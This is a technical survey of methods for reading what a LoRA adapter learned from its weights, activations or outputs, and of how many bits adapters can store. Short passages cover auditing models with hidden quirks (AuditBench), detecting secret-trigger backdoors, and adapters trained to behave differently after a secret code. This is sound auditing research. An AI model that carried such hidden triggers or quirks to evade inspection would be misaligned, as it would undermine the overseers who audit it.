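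Comparing vectors by cosine can make one vector the nearest neighbour of many others that aren't similar to it in meaning. This happens because, in many dimensions, most vectors are almost equally far apart, so one slightly closer to the average can be the nearest to many others. Nielsen and colleagues call such vectors nuisance hubs. They recommend correcting for them and list eleven published methods.

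A reader has to count hubs again for directions from an update, because they are a different kind of query. Twenty rank-8 adapters with 72 readable matrices each give 11,520 output directions. Their top-ten lists have 115,200 places, so in a vocabulary of 150,000 the average token appears less than once. A token that appears 100 times is a hub, and the reader can remove it or compare its score for a given direction with its usual score. Random directions won't work for this count if the lookup uses cosine, because every embedding has the same distribution of cosines with random directions, while hubs mostly arise from what real update directions have in common.

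Cosine similarity ignores length, so a rare, barely trained token with a short embedding can rank first even though the direction would hardly raise its logit. Ranking by dot product removes this false match but can also hide a rare word that was in the text. Running both lookups helps, and tokens that appear in only one should be treated with suspicion.

### One direction that stands for a concept

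Even a clear list may describe what the adapter does rather than the words in its training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that some adapters in effect add a single vector with varying strength. One adapter for Gemma 3 12B learned from examples to choose the safe option over the risky one, without labels saying which was which. The ten tokens closest to its added vector in layer 22 included "lowering", "cautious", "reductions" and "cautions", as well as Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Kannada words, or pieces of words, for lowering or reducing.

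Those foreign words probably appear because the adapter pushes the model towards a concept of caution it already had, and related words in many languages lie in roughly that direction. They are unlikely to have come from the training examples. A lookup can then identify the subject of the training without recovering its text.

The researchers checked that the single direction was enough. For several tasks, they trained one constant vector in place of an adapter, and it generalised as well as LoRA or better. The exceptions were tasks with a hidden trigger, where both methods generalised poorly.

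Other tasks gave no readable words, even when the answer was a single name. In one, the model had to work out which real city a code name stood for, and in another, what an unnamed function computed. The vectors learned on these tasks bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, the model's activation for the real name minus its activation for the code name. Vectors from different random seeds also had low cosine similarity with each other. Training can evidently store the same fact along several directions, and a lookup would miss most of them.

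Sun and colleagues report a similar difficulty with directions they knew to be effective. They subtracted a model's activations without an instruction from its activations with the instruction, and added the average difference to the base model, which then followed the instruction much more often. But when they projected these "task vectors" onto the vocabulary, only the vectors for instructions about explicit structure gave partly recognisable format words. The other projections were diffuse. The vectors are activations, not weight updates, so the result is only indirect evidence about adapters.

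### Strong directions without stored content

It is tempting to treat a dominant direction as a sign that the adapter learned something definite. Altaf compared the strongest directions of several updates with those of pure noise, taken from the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table shows the share of an update's energy in its strongest direction, averaged over matrices:

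| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia with shuffled words | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| None (noise) | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Every real update is far more concentrated than noise, but the most concentrated one comes from text with no word order, so a dominant direction is poor evidence of a coherent document. Altaf tested whether frequent tokens explain why that update is the most concentrated. Frequent tokens alone don't explain it, because the updates for instructions and code also lined up with token frequency.

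In another experiment, Altaf used DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one of two answers. One run used the original preferences, and the other reversed them in a random half of the pairs, which kept the text but left no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is about chance. Yet the 16 strongest output directions of the two updates overlapped by 0.27, almost as much as those of two runs with real preferences (0.28). An overlap of 1 means the same set of directions, and random sets give about 0.04. Words read from these directions would therefore probably reveal little about which answers the training favoured.

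Even subtracting the wrong base model produces a convincing spectrum. Altaf found that the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B model was not trained from the main published version of its base. The weights of these two models have a cosine similarity of 0.00, yet their difference stood out from noise at least as much as the true update did. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves most weights almost unchanged, so one should check that the two models have a cosine similarity near 1 before looking up any words.

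Rounding can also distort an update recovered by subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones. In the update from OLMo's DPO stage, whose weights are stored in the 16-bit format BF16, 39% of the entries were exactly zero, and only 13% of the directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. A separate adapter file avoids most of this problem because it stores the update's small factors directly.

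### What chance alone produces

The cosine between a random direction and any fixed vector in d dimensions is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. For the best of N independent vectors, a simple estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 11.9}{4096}} = 0.076$$

with N = 150,000 and d = 4,096. This slightly overestimates the average, which is about 0.070. Around one random direction in twenty will have a best match above 0.078, so a single cosine of 0.08 is mild evidence if someone chose the direction in advance.

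The threshold rises with every extra direction searched:

| Search | Best cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|
| One direction, 768 dimensions, 50,000 tokens | 0.15 |
| One direction, 4,096 dimensions, 150,000 tokens | 0.07 |
| Both ends of 576 directions, 4,096 dimensions, 150,000 tokens | 0.09 |

The last row corresponds to a rank-8 adapter with 72 matrices that write to the residual stream. If someone searches them all and reports the best match, noise alone would produce a cosine of 0.09.

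These figures assume that embeddings are random and independent, which they aren't. If they were independent, the correlation between a random direction's scores and the frequencies of tens of thousands of tokens would rarely exceed 0.02. In Altaf's frequency test on Qwen's actual table, one random direction in twenty had a correlation above 0.19. The only reliable chance level is therefore one measured on the model itself, by scoring a few thousand random directions against its embedding table with the same method.

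Because related tokens have similar embeddings, a random direction can also produce a list that looks meaningful. Suppose a random direction has a cosine of 0.07 with "reduce". A token that has a cosine of 0.5 with "reduce" then has an expected cosine of 0.035 with the direction, and about a 3% chance of reaching the 0.06 needed for the top ten, compared with under 0.01% for an unrelated token. If the vocabulary contains 60 such relatives of "reduce", counting other forms and translations, about two will appear with it in the list.

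The caution list above deserves this check. Its ten scores were 0.07 to 0.08. The study presents them as logits, but its overview suggests they are cosines, in which case a random direction in a model of that size should score about 0.06 to 0.07. The scores alone are weak evidence. The list is more convincing because eight of its ten tokens concern caution or reduction, and because the share of such tokens across layers 20 to 29 roughly followed how well the adapter worked in each layer. These tokens were identified by hand, so judging tokens from random directions in the same way would be a useful comparison.

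### Five controls

Each of these controls removes a different explanation for a good result:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| An adapter trained on other text | Whether any adapter for this model would give the same words |
| Random directions | Whether the match is stronger than the embedding table gives by chance |
| Shuffled embeddings | Whether the overlap with the document depends on the right words having the right vectors |
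| Word frequency in unrelated documents | Whether the recovered words are just common |
| Several training seeds | Whether the words come from the text or from one particular run |

The most useful control is to test with the wrong adapter, because this keeps the base model, the training method and the reader the same. Swadha and colleagues tested a writer that turns an adapter's numbers into a learned prompt. It covered 22.7% of the documents' key instructions, compared with 16.1% for the keyword writer, but it still covered 22.5% when given another skill's adapter. The learned prompt added almost nothing, and the score presumably came from the keywords and retrieved instruction lines that the writer also received.

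The wrong adapter should come from text on a similar subject. The word "inventory" ranked first for the researchers' household-game adapter, but it also ranked first for an ordinary adapter trained on the same games. If they had compared their adapter with one for tax law instead, the word would have looked like a discovery. Shared wording also matters. With the wrong recitation adapter, the researchers' trained writers covered about 2% of the instructions in one set of skills but 9–13% in a set full of similar code. For the input side, the comparison should also include an adapter with the same random seed, if possible, because the two adapters then start from the same A and will share any words that come from it.

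Random directions are a fair control for a lookup. Their length doesn't affect the ranking for a single direction, but it does when scores are added across directions, so the random directions should have the same strengths as the real ones. They are less suitable for methods that run the model, which may fail only because the random update has broken the model. Altaf added random updates the same size as the real post-training update to Qwen3-0.6B, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

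Shuffling the embeddings assigns each vector to a random token. The table still contains the same vectors, so the best cosine doesn't change, but the number of resulting words that occur in the document does. Shuffling only among tokens of similar frequency is a stricter test, because a full shuffle would replace "the" with a rare token and make the real list look better than it is.

We can use unrelated documents to estimate how many matches to expect by chance. Suppose 14 of 40 listed words occur in the document. If each word occurs in 30% of unrelated documents on average, we would expect 12 matches anyway, so 14 is weak evidence. If the average is 5%, we would expect only 2, and 14 is strong evidence. The unrelated documents should be similar in length and format, since long documents contain more words and instruction files share many headings.

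Repeating the training with other seeds shows which words persist. In Altaf's experiments, the strongest 16 output directions of two Qwen runs overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32 when the runs used the same kind of data, and by 0.20 to 0.22 when they used different data. On SmolLM2, the overlap was 0.34 to 0.51 for the same kind of data and 0.12 to 0.13 for different data. A word that appears for every seed may therefore reflect fine-tuning in general, particularly on Qwen. To count as evidence of the training text, a word should appear for every seed on that text and disappear when the model is trained on different text.

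### Plausible words and preset scores

Someone who reads token lists by eye makes many choices that affect the result: the layer, the direction, which end of the ranking to read, how many tokens to consider and what counts as related. A reader with a thousand lists to choose from can easily find one that fits a known document. Knowing the document also makes vague words look relevant, so "reduction" could count as a hit for cooking, tax or risk.

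With a preset score, the researcher makes these choices before comparing the list with the document. For example, they might pool all 72 matrices, keep the top 40 words, count how many occur in the document and subtract the number expected from unrelated documents. The researcher can develop the rule on some adapters but must test it on others. If the score is the best result over several layers, each control's score must also be the best over those same layers.

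If the result is a meaning instead of exact words, a judge who doesn't know the answer can test it by choosing among alternatives. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests single neurons in Gemma this way. A judge model chooses among five descriptions, the correct one and four from random neurons in the same layer, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For adapters, the judge could be given a token list and choose among five documents on similar subjects.

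We can also use the same score to work out how many controls are needed. If the right adapter's list scores higher than the lists from 19 wrong adapters, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. With 99 wrong adapters, it is 1 in 100. We can't calculate this probability from a single adapter's list, even if the list looks convincing.

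## Other ways to read the same adapter

A projection uses only the weight update, but the update's effect also depends on the input. Even a strong direction in the update has no effect on inputs perpendicular to it. Some methods therefore run the adapted model. Others learn how weights correspond to text from thousands of example adapters, without running the adapted model.

Swadha and colleagues ran the model with each of their three household-game adapters, where projection had ranked the hidden-rule words first even for the adapter without a rule. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 200 game states and averaged each adapted model's difference from the base model. They then subtracted the mean over the three adapters from each average and compared the results with the output embeddings. In layer 26, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with that rule, and 447th and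 5,113th for the other two. In layer 24, "look" ranked first for its own adapter, and 222nd and 4,400th for the others.

They chose those layers after seeing the results. Centring over only three adapters also exaggerates the contrast, because a word's three scores then add up to zero, so a high score for one adapter forces a low average for the other two. Even so, this method distinguished the two rules, which projecting the weights failed to do with or without centring.

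### Comparing two models on unrelated text

Someone inspecting an unknown adapter has no game states to run it on, but ordinary web text may be enough. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 random passages. For each position, they averaged the difference between the two models' residual streams at the middle layer.

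They then turned this average difference into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a short prompt and records which token the model predicts next. They also added the difference to the residual stream while the fine-tuned model was writing, which made its answers resemble the training data. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, Patchscope returned "Culinary" and "masterful". With the difference added, the same model wrote a heading about a cake baking method when asked for a joke about a barista.

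To test the method, Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained to do. The agent identified the broad objective for 91% of the models when it could also ask them up to five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. On details, the agent's answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them.

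The traces are clear because every training text shared a subject, so the model could lower its loss by making that subject more likely in every context. Removing the direction made the models worse at predicting their training data. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, even when there was only a tenth as much of it as training text. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 points. Chat training on varied data left little or no trace. Training an adapter on a single document is about as narrow as training gets, so the method should work well there, though it would mostly recover the document's subject.

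In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' logits instead, so they don't need access to the activations. At each position in a body of web text, they list the tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token appears across the lists. This found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training text. They attribute this to logit differences also showing small changes among unlikely tokens, which rarely affect what the model writes.

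They also grouped tokens whose logits rose in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents, so the method can recover some of a document's format as well as its vocabulary. On models with deliberately injected biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

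*Watch the Weights* (2025) keeps the singular vectors of the update but interprets them by running text through the model and measuring the cosine similarity between the activations and each of the strongest singular vectors. The texts with the highest similarity serve as a label for the direction. The direction doesn't have to resemble any token embedding, which avoids much of the trouble that projection has in deeper layers. In the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, the method found training on marketing strategies and on writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It also stopped up to 100% of attacks that used a secret trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of inputs. But a direction that responds to an unusual phrase stays unlabelled until someone runs text containing that phrase.

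### Weights, activations and outputs on the same adapters

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compared three kinds of access on the simpler task of naming the domain of the training data. Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B on 18 public datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. A classifier was then tested on adapters from a dataset it had never seen, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

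The classifier was right 42% of the time using the weights, 61% using activations and 64% using outputs. The outputs were answers to bland prompts such as "Describe your morning routine," and the result was the same without token probabilities. With only 18 datasets, the uncertainty is large. When Rane resampled whole datasets, the 95% interval for the weights ran from 19% to 64%, so the 42% could be due to chance.

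Rane's results don't show that weights contain less information than outputs, because the weight features covered only the sizes of the updates and their singular values. They left out the singular directions, which a projection uses. The features also changed with rank, and the classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical. Yet the same features identified the exact dataset every time when the classifier had seen another adapter trained on it, even one trained on a different sample. The weights clearly differ from dataset to dataset, but these features didn't capture what datasets in one domain have in common.

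### Finding public text with the same effect

Another approach is to search for existing text that would have produced a similar update. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, do this with gradients. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ_f the fine-tuned ones. A training step on a text x moves the weights along −∇ℓ(x), so they look for a set of texts 𝓑 whose combined step points from θ₀ towards θ_f:

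$$\max_{\mathcal{B}}\ \Big(-\sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \nabla \ell(x;\theta_0)\Big) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

Trying every set of texts is impossible, so the method adds one text at a time and takes the running total into account. It computes gradients only for the last layer and compresses them with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. It also repeats the comparison at points on the straight line between θ₀ and θ_f, since gradients change during training.

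AG News is a task of sorting news stories into four categories. A new model trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages, labeled by the fine-tuned model, reached 80.1% accuracy on this task, compared with 88.3% for one trained on the real data. Randomly chosen passages labeled by the same fine-tuned model gave 65.6%, so the gain of 14.5 points comes from the selection. Choosing the passages with the best individual scores gave only 48.0%, because they were too similar to each other.

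The selected text works as a substitute for the training text but isn't much closer to it in wording. Vocabulary overlap with the real data rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on AG News. The overlap hardly changed for Llama models fine-tuned on web documents, although perplexity for the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 3.31 to 2.30, compared with 2.01 with the real data. On the 1-billion-parameter model, taking the passages with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well as matching gradients (2.63 against 2.61). The method can find the original text only if that text is in the collection it searches.

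### Learning to translate weights into text

A learned reader treats the adapter's numbers as a language to translate. In Swadha and colleagues' learned-prompt writer, which did as well with a wrong adapter as with the right one, a transformer compresses all 252 matrix updates into a short prompt for the model that writes the document. To find out how much the writer took from the adapter itself, the researchers measured the adapter gap:

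$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{1}{|s|}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\Big[\log q\big(s \mid x; \Delta(s)\big) - \log q\big(s \mid x; \Delta(s')\big)\Big]$$

Here s is the original document, |s| its length in tokens, Δ(s) its adapter, Δ(s′) the adapter of another skill, x the prompt, and q the probability the reader assigns to the document. The gap is zero for a reader that ignores the adapter. Multiplying the gap by |s| and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

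For the learned prompt, the gap was 0.001 nats per token, or about one bit for a document of 1,000 tokens. The best of five variants reached 0.006, or nearly nine bits, less than the 13.4 bits needed to identify the skill. The gap was just as small on the training skills, so overfitting doesn't explain the failure. But when the researchers trained on only eight skills, the reader used the adapter fully, with a loss of 0.000 for the right adapter and 0.731 for a wrong one. So the channel can carry information, but training on thousands of skills didn't teach the reader to use it.

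Other learned readers do better. Han and colleagues train theirs to predict labels, such as the accuracy of each of 10,000 adapters on a science quiz. *LoRAcles* trains language models to take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. It trains adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trains the reader to answer questions about those documents, so the training data is easy to make. One training question is what the model "was trained to know or do", and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma. According to the model card for one version, *LoRAcle*, the reader receives the update as compressed "direction tokens" and never runs the fine-tuned model.

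The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA-trained models with 14 kinds of hidden quirk. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* also uses it. *LoRAcles* reports the best results on it so far, with performance improving as the number of training adapters grew to 100,000. But the readers also hallucinate and detect only the most prominent changes. The model card *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* warns that accepting loose paraphrases inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

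The same card describes an early version that scored 0% on AuditBench and showed no difference between right and wrong adapters, much like the learned prompt. It failed because the size of the direction tokens varied 32-fold with the adapter's rank. After the developers corrected this, the score peaked at 48.2%. Swadha and colleagues' adapters all had rank 8, so their reader must have failed for some other reason. Still, the "one bit" is best taken as a measurement of that reader, not of what the weights contain.

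### Making the adapted model write the document

Translating weights into text requires the reader to work out what the network would do with them. The network can already do that, so Swadha and colleagues also tried leaving the adapter in place and training the adapted model to write its document. They call this the Executing Writer. They freeze the base model θ and the adapter Δ(s), add a second adapter φ of rank 16, and train only φ:

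$$\max_{\phi}\ \sum_{s}\sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \log P_{\phi}\big(s_t \mid x,\, s_{<t};\ \theta, \Delta(s)\big)$$

P is the probability that the model, with both adapters attached, assigns to token s_t of the document, given the prompt x and all earlier tokens. The prompt contains the request "Write the SKILL.md document". All skills share the same φ, so it has to learn a general way to make an adapted model write out what its adapter stores. One version gets only the request, and another also gets keywords and retrieved instruction lines, excluding lines from the document itself.

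The researchers measured coverage on 37 test skills whose adapters came from a hypernetwork, and the adapter gap on 100 others. Coverage, as before, is the share of the original's key instructions that the recovered document contains. "Unsupported" is the share of the recovered document that has no basis in the original:

| Reader | Coverage | Coverage, wrong adapter | Gap, bits per 1,000 tokens | Unsupported |
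|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar training document | 26.9% | | | 66% |
| Writer with keywords and retrieved lines | 22.3% | 1.6% | 180 | 54% |
| Learned prompt, 8-billion-parameter writer | 20.9% | 23.1% | 1 | 55% |
| Executing Writer with text | 43.7% | 1.3% | 5,260 | 39% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% | 5,210 | 39% |

The two Executing Writers read adapters from different versions of the hypernetwork, so the five-point gap between them doesn't measure how much the extra text helps. A second judge model gave every method higher scores but also put the Executing Writers far ahead, at about 60% against 33% for the writer with keywords and lines.

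The 5,260 bits exceed the roughly 2,500 that a 1,000-token document needs because a wrong adapter is worse than no adapter, since it points the writer at another document. Compared with no adapter, the gain is about 2,090 bits, which leaves about 420 bits that the adapter doesn't supply.

The reader has over four fifths of the necessary bits but recovers fewer than half of the instructions, probably because the bits are measured in a test that always gives the writer the correct text so far and has it predict only the next token. When the writer works on its own, one wrong word can make the rest of the document depart from the original. The recovered version of a skill for choosing among animation tools, for example, began with the right heading structure but then added a second tier of requirements that the original lacked. It ran to almost twice the original length, with a coverage of 27%.

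An earlier method with the same design has a narrower goal. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an added adapter to make a fine-tuned model name what it had learned. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic only after a secret code, and trained on all but 100 of them. On those 100, the model was asked "What topic were you trained on?" without the code, and its answers scored 4.76 out of 5. Asking the model 20 ordinary questions and having another model guess the topic from the answers scored 1.38.

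Goel and colleagues also tested longer answers. They trained 8,860 adapters, each on 100 invented news stories that shared a headline, but left the headline out of the training data. The reader recovered the headline better than a model that summarised a story written by the adapted model. But a reader trained for hidden topics was useless for headlines, and vice versa. The added adapter seems to learn to extract one kind of answer, so the Executing Writer's success with skills may not carry over to other kinds of document.

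Hypernetwork adapters can also be read without training a reader. Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, loaded adapters that Doc-to-LoRA had made from documents and asked the model questions. With the adapter for an Italian recipe, the model correctly identified the cheese as Pecorino Romano. They also took all the physics papers in a field, averaged the vectors from which the hypernetwork builds their adapters, and asked the resulting model to name the field. Judges accepted 73.3% of the names. As they shortened a document's vector, the answers became more general, until only stock phrases from the base model remained. For abstracts written from mixtures of two papers, 56% of the output tokens also occurred in one of the papers, but many of those would be common words.

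### Stored documents and learned behaviour

How much the Executing Writer recovers depends mostly on how the adapter was made. Swadha and colleagues trained recitation adapters, which only had to print a document word for word, and gave them to the same two writers without retraining the writers. The documents included 41 skills from SkillsBench, a public benchmark. The writers recovered 80–84% of the prose instructions from rank-16 adapters and 90–93% from rank-64 ones. At rank 64, they reproduced hundreds of consecutive lines almost verbatim. Every adapter could reproduce its document exactly, so the lower rank made the text harder for the writers to recover but didn't prevent the adapter from storing it.

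The recovered documents also helped the base model perform tasks. The researchers wrote 323 tasks that depended on the skills. The base model scored 55.5% on them with no document and 77.0% with the original. With documents recovered from rank-64 recitation adapters, it scored 73.8–75.1%, a gain 85–91% as large as the original's.

For behavioural adapters, which come from context distillation, the writers recovered only 1–2% of the prose instructions, and their documents gave the base model no benefit. The adapters did contain the skills, since attaching them gave the model 47–58% of the original document's benefit. A wrong adapter, used as a control, scored higher than the right one, at 8.3%. It probably led the writer to recite another skill's document, and these skills share a lot of standard code and phrasing.

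Part of the failure comes from the writers' training, which included only adapters that stored their documents. In a smaller experiment, Swadha and colleagues trained a writer on 45 behavioural adapters. The writer's loss was about 0.7 nats per token lower with the right adapter than with a wrong one, so the writer was using the adapter. But on eight new skills it recovered only 7.3% of the content, compared with 1.2% with a wrong adapter, and the difference was not statistically significant. The writer had memorised its training documents, and its output tended to match the general area of a new skill but not the specifics. For a skill about architecture diagrams, it wrote about an AI assistant for code review and documentation.

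Training the reader on a few hundred adapters might improve this, but the most we can expect from any reader is a new document with the same effect as the original. A behavioural adapter is trained on answers, so two documents that lead to the same answers should produce much the same adapter. An instruction that wasn't relevant to any of the 240 or so training requests is not stored in the adapter.

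Swadha and colleagues therefore tried a reader that uses only behaviour. A Claude agent ran the base and adapted models on the same tasks, looked for differences in their behaviour, and wrote a skill based on them. With the two hidden-rule adapters for the household game, it stated the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated a wrong one. But when the base model received these skills, it won while following the rule in only 0.5% of games for one rule and 5.3% for the other. It did little better with a skill that stated the rule outright (3% and 19%). The game results alone would suggest that the reader had failed, even though the skills it wrote usually stated the correct rule.

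### What each reader needs

All of these readers need the base model. The table sorts them by what they recover, starting with the least, and lists what else they need:

| Recovered | Reader | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of the data | Rane | Adapters from datasets of known domain |
| Text with a similar effect | Morris and colleagues | A large text collection and the training settings |
| Subject or main behaviour | *Watch the Weights* | Text that activates the right directions |
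| Subject or main behaviour | Goel and colleagues, *LoRAcles* | Thousands of example adapters |
| Subject and some content words | Minder and colleagues, Kocher and colleagues | Ordinary web text |
| Single rules of behaviour | Swadha and colleagues' agent | Tasks on which the two models differ |
| About 40% of instructions | Executing Writer, hypernetwork adapters | Over 10,000 documents with their adapters |
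| Over 90% of instructions, often verbatim | Executing Writer, rank-64 recitation adapters | The same |

The last two rows and the 1–2% for behavioural adapters all come from the same reader, so you can't judge much about a reader from its score without knowing how the adapters were trained. A reader that needs thousands of example adapters is practical for a laboratory with a hypernetwork, but not for most people who download a single file. For them, comparing the two models on web text is the most practical option, and a projection needs even less computation.

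### Text that the reader already knew

A trained reader is itself a language model, so once it identifies a document's subject, it may fill in the rest from what it learned in training.

Running the reader with a wrong adapter tests whether the writer gives generic advice that would suit any skill. The learned prompt fails this test, and the Executing Writer passes it easily. But a wrong adapter also supplies the wrong subject, so a low score with one doesn't show how much of the right answer the writer could have guessed from the subject alone.

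Submitting the most similar training document is a better check on that. On the 30 skills without near-copies in the training data, that document covered 15.3% of the instructions, compared with 37–40% for the Executing Writers. Recovering details that are hard to guess is stronger evidence. From rank-64 recitation adapters, the writers recovered 91–94% of identifiers such as file paths, commands and flags, which the researchers counted by a fixed rule without a judge. Some doubt remains for the hypernetwork's adapters, since 39% of what the writers produced had no support in the original. Mansuri and colleagues saw the same problem on a small scale, when the output for a mixture of two recipes included heavy cream, which was in neither.

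Mansuri and colleagues also checked whether any average of papers would yield a plausible field name. They averaged papers drawn at random from across physics, and the judges accepted none of the resulting names. This shows that the names depend on the papers, but not how much detail about the papers the vector holds, because the base model already contains the names of fields.

The objection is strongest for the agent, because the agent can learn a task by trying it. On the household game, the base model won 25% of the test games and the adapted model won 81%. Skills that the agent wrote from the adapter raised the base model to 58%, while skills it wrote from a wrong adapter raised it to 52%, a difference within the noise. When a stronger agent could see the scores and revise its skill over five rounds, it reached 65% with the adapter and 67% without any adapter. The skills were useful,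 and one raised Llama-3.1-8B, which can't load the adapter, from 5% to 55%. But they weren't good evidence of what the adapter contained, since a sensible player would come up with much the same advice.

The adapter made a clear difference on arbitrary conventions. One adapter converted commands for Docker, a tool for running software in containers, into configuration files with a fixed project name and other choices that nobody could guess. Skills written from this adapter led the base model to produce exactly the right file 21% of the time, while skills from a wrong adapter never did. On an invented rule for sorting support tickets, skills from the right adapter scored 87% and skills from a wrong one scored 65%. Part of that rule could be guessed, so without the wrong-adapter control, the full 87% would have looked like information from the adapter.

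## How many bits an adapter can store

Researchers can measure an adapter's capacity without a reader by training adapters to memorise as much data as possible, then using the adapted model's predictions to count the stored bits.

### Code length

A language model can be the core of a compression program. If the model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, recording that token takes one bit, and at a probability of 1/8 it takes three. The code length of a whole sequence x is

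$$\ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

where p(x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that has memorised a sequence gives its tokens high probabilities, which shortens the code. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turned this into a measure of memory, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* applies it to adapters:

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\ -\log_2 Q(x) - \ell(x)\big)$$

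Here Q is the distribution that the sequence x came from, and −log₂ Q(x) is the code length for someone who knows Q but has never seen x. The memorised bits m(x) are how many fewer bits it takes to encode x using the trained model.

Morris and colleagues prefer this to checking whether a model can output a text, because the right prompt can make a model output almost any string, and because a model that can add will give the correct answer to a sum it has never seen.

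With natural text, nobody knows Q. Training on a contract shortens its code partly because the adapter stores that contract and partly because it learns how contracts are usually worded. Both studies avoid this problem by training on random tokens. If each token is drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, it takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to encode, and a sequence of 64 takes exactly 704. There is no language to learn, and no sequence helps to predict another, so a consistent saving on the training sequences can only come from storing them. Luck contributes very little, because the chance of saving k bits or more on a sequence the model hasn't seen is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a thousand for ten bits.

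### Models trained from scratch

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of random sequences. The number of memorised bits rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter takes up 16 bits in the file, so most of that space holds no training data. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

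Other tasks give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random sequences of zeros and ones. They counted a sequence only if the model predicted at least 90% of its bits correctly, so half-learned sequences added nothing to their total.

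In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that short training and limited tuning make such figures too low. They cite earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. In their own experiments, they trained a one-layer model on up to 49,920 random facts, as many as 40,000 times each. The width needed to memorise them all grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

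That doesn't show that an adapter's capacity also grows exponentially, because Basareh and colleagues trained the embedding table, which adapters usually leave frozen. The table grew with the number of facts, while the model's other weights grew far more slowly. The information in random facts grows at least in proportion to their number, so beyond some size the table must hold most of it. The point about training time does apply to adapters.

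### Adapters on a small model

For its main measurements, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* used a four-layer model with 2.2 million parameters, pretrained on Wikipedia text. This is small enough to train for 256,000 steps. The table shows bits per trainable parameter at three training lengths:

| Trained weights | Number | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
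| Whole model | 2.2M | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197K | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP, rank 5 | 38K | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37K | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12K | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention, rank 8 | 37K | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36K | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The whole-model figure of 3.95 is close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision. The best LoRA adapter reached 86% of the whole-model figure.

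These adapters were close to full. After 128,000 steps, the rank-16 adapter had stored 620,000 of the 1.4 million bits in its dataset. It stored the same amount when the dataset was doubled, and only 653,000 bits when the dataset was doubled again. On 1,024 random sequences that weren't in the training data, every run saved less than 0.25 bits per sequence.

Capacity grew a little faster than rank. A rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many parameters as a rank-1 adapter, but it stored about 23 times as many bits. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that capacity rises with rank, but it reports a trade-off between total capacity and efficiency per parameter, whereas the figures above show both increasing. The results may differ because that paper measured capacity differently, as the largest amount of knowledge an adapter could take on before accuracy fell below a threshold.

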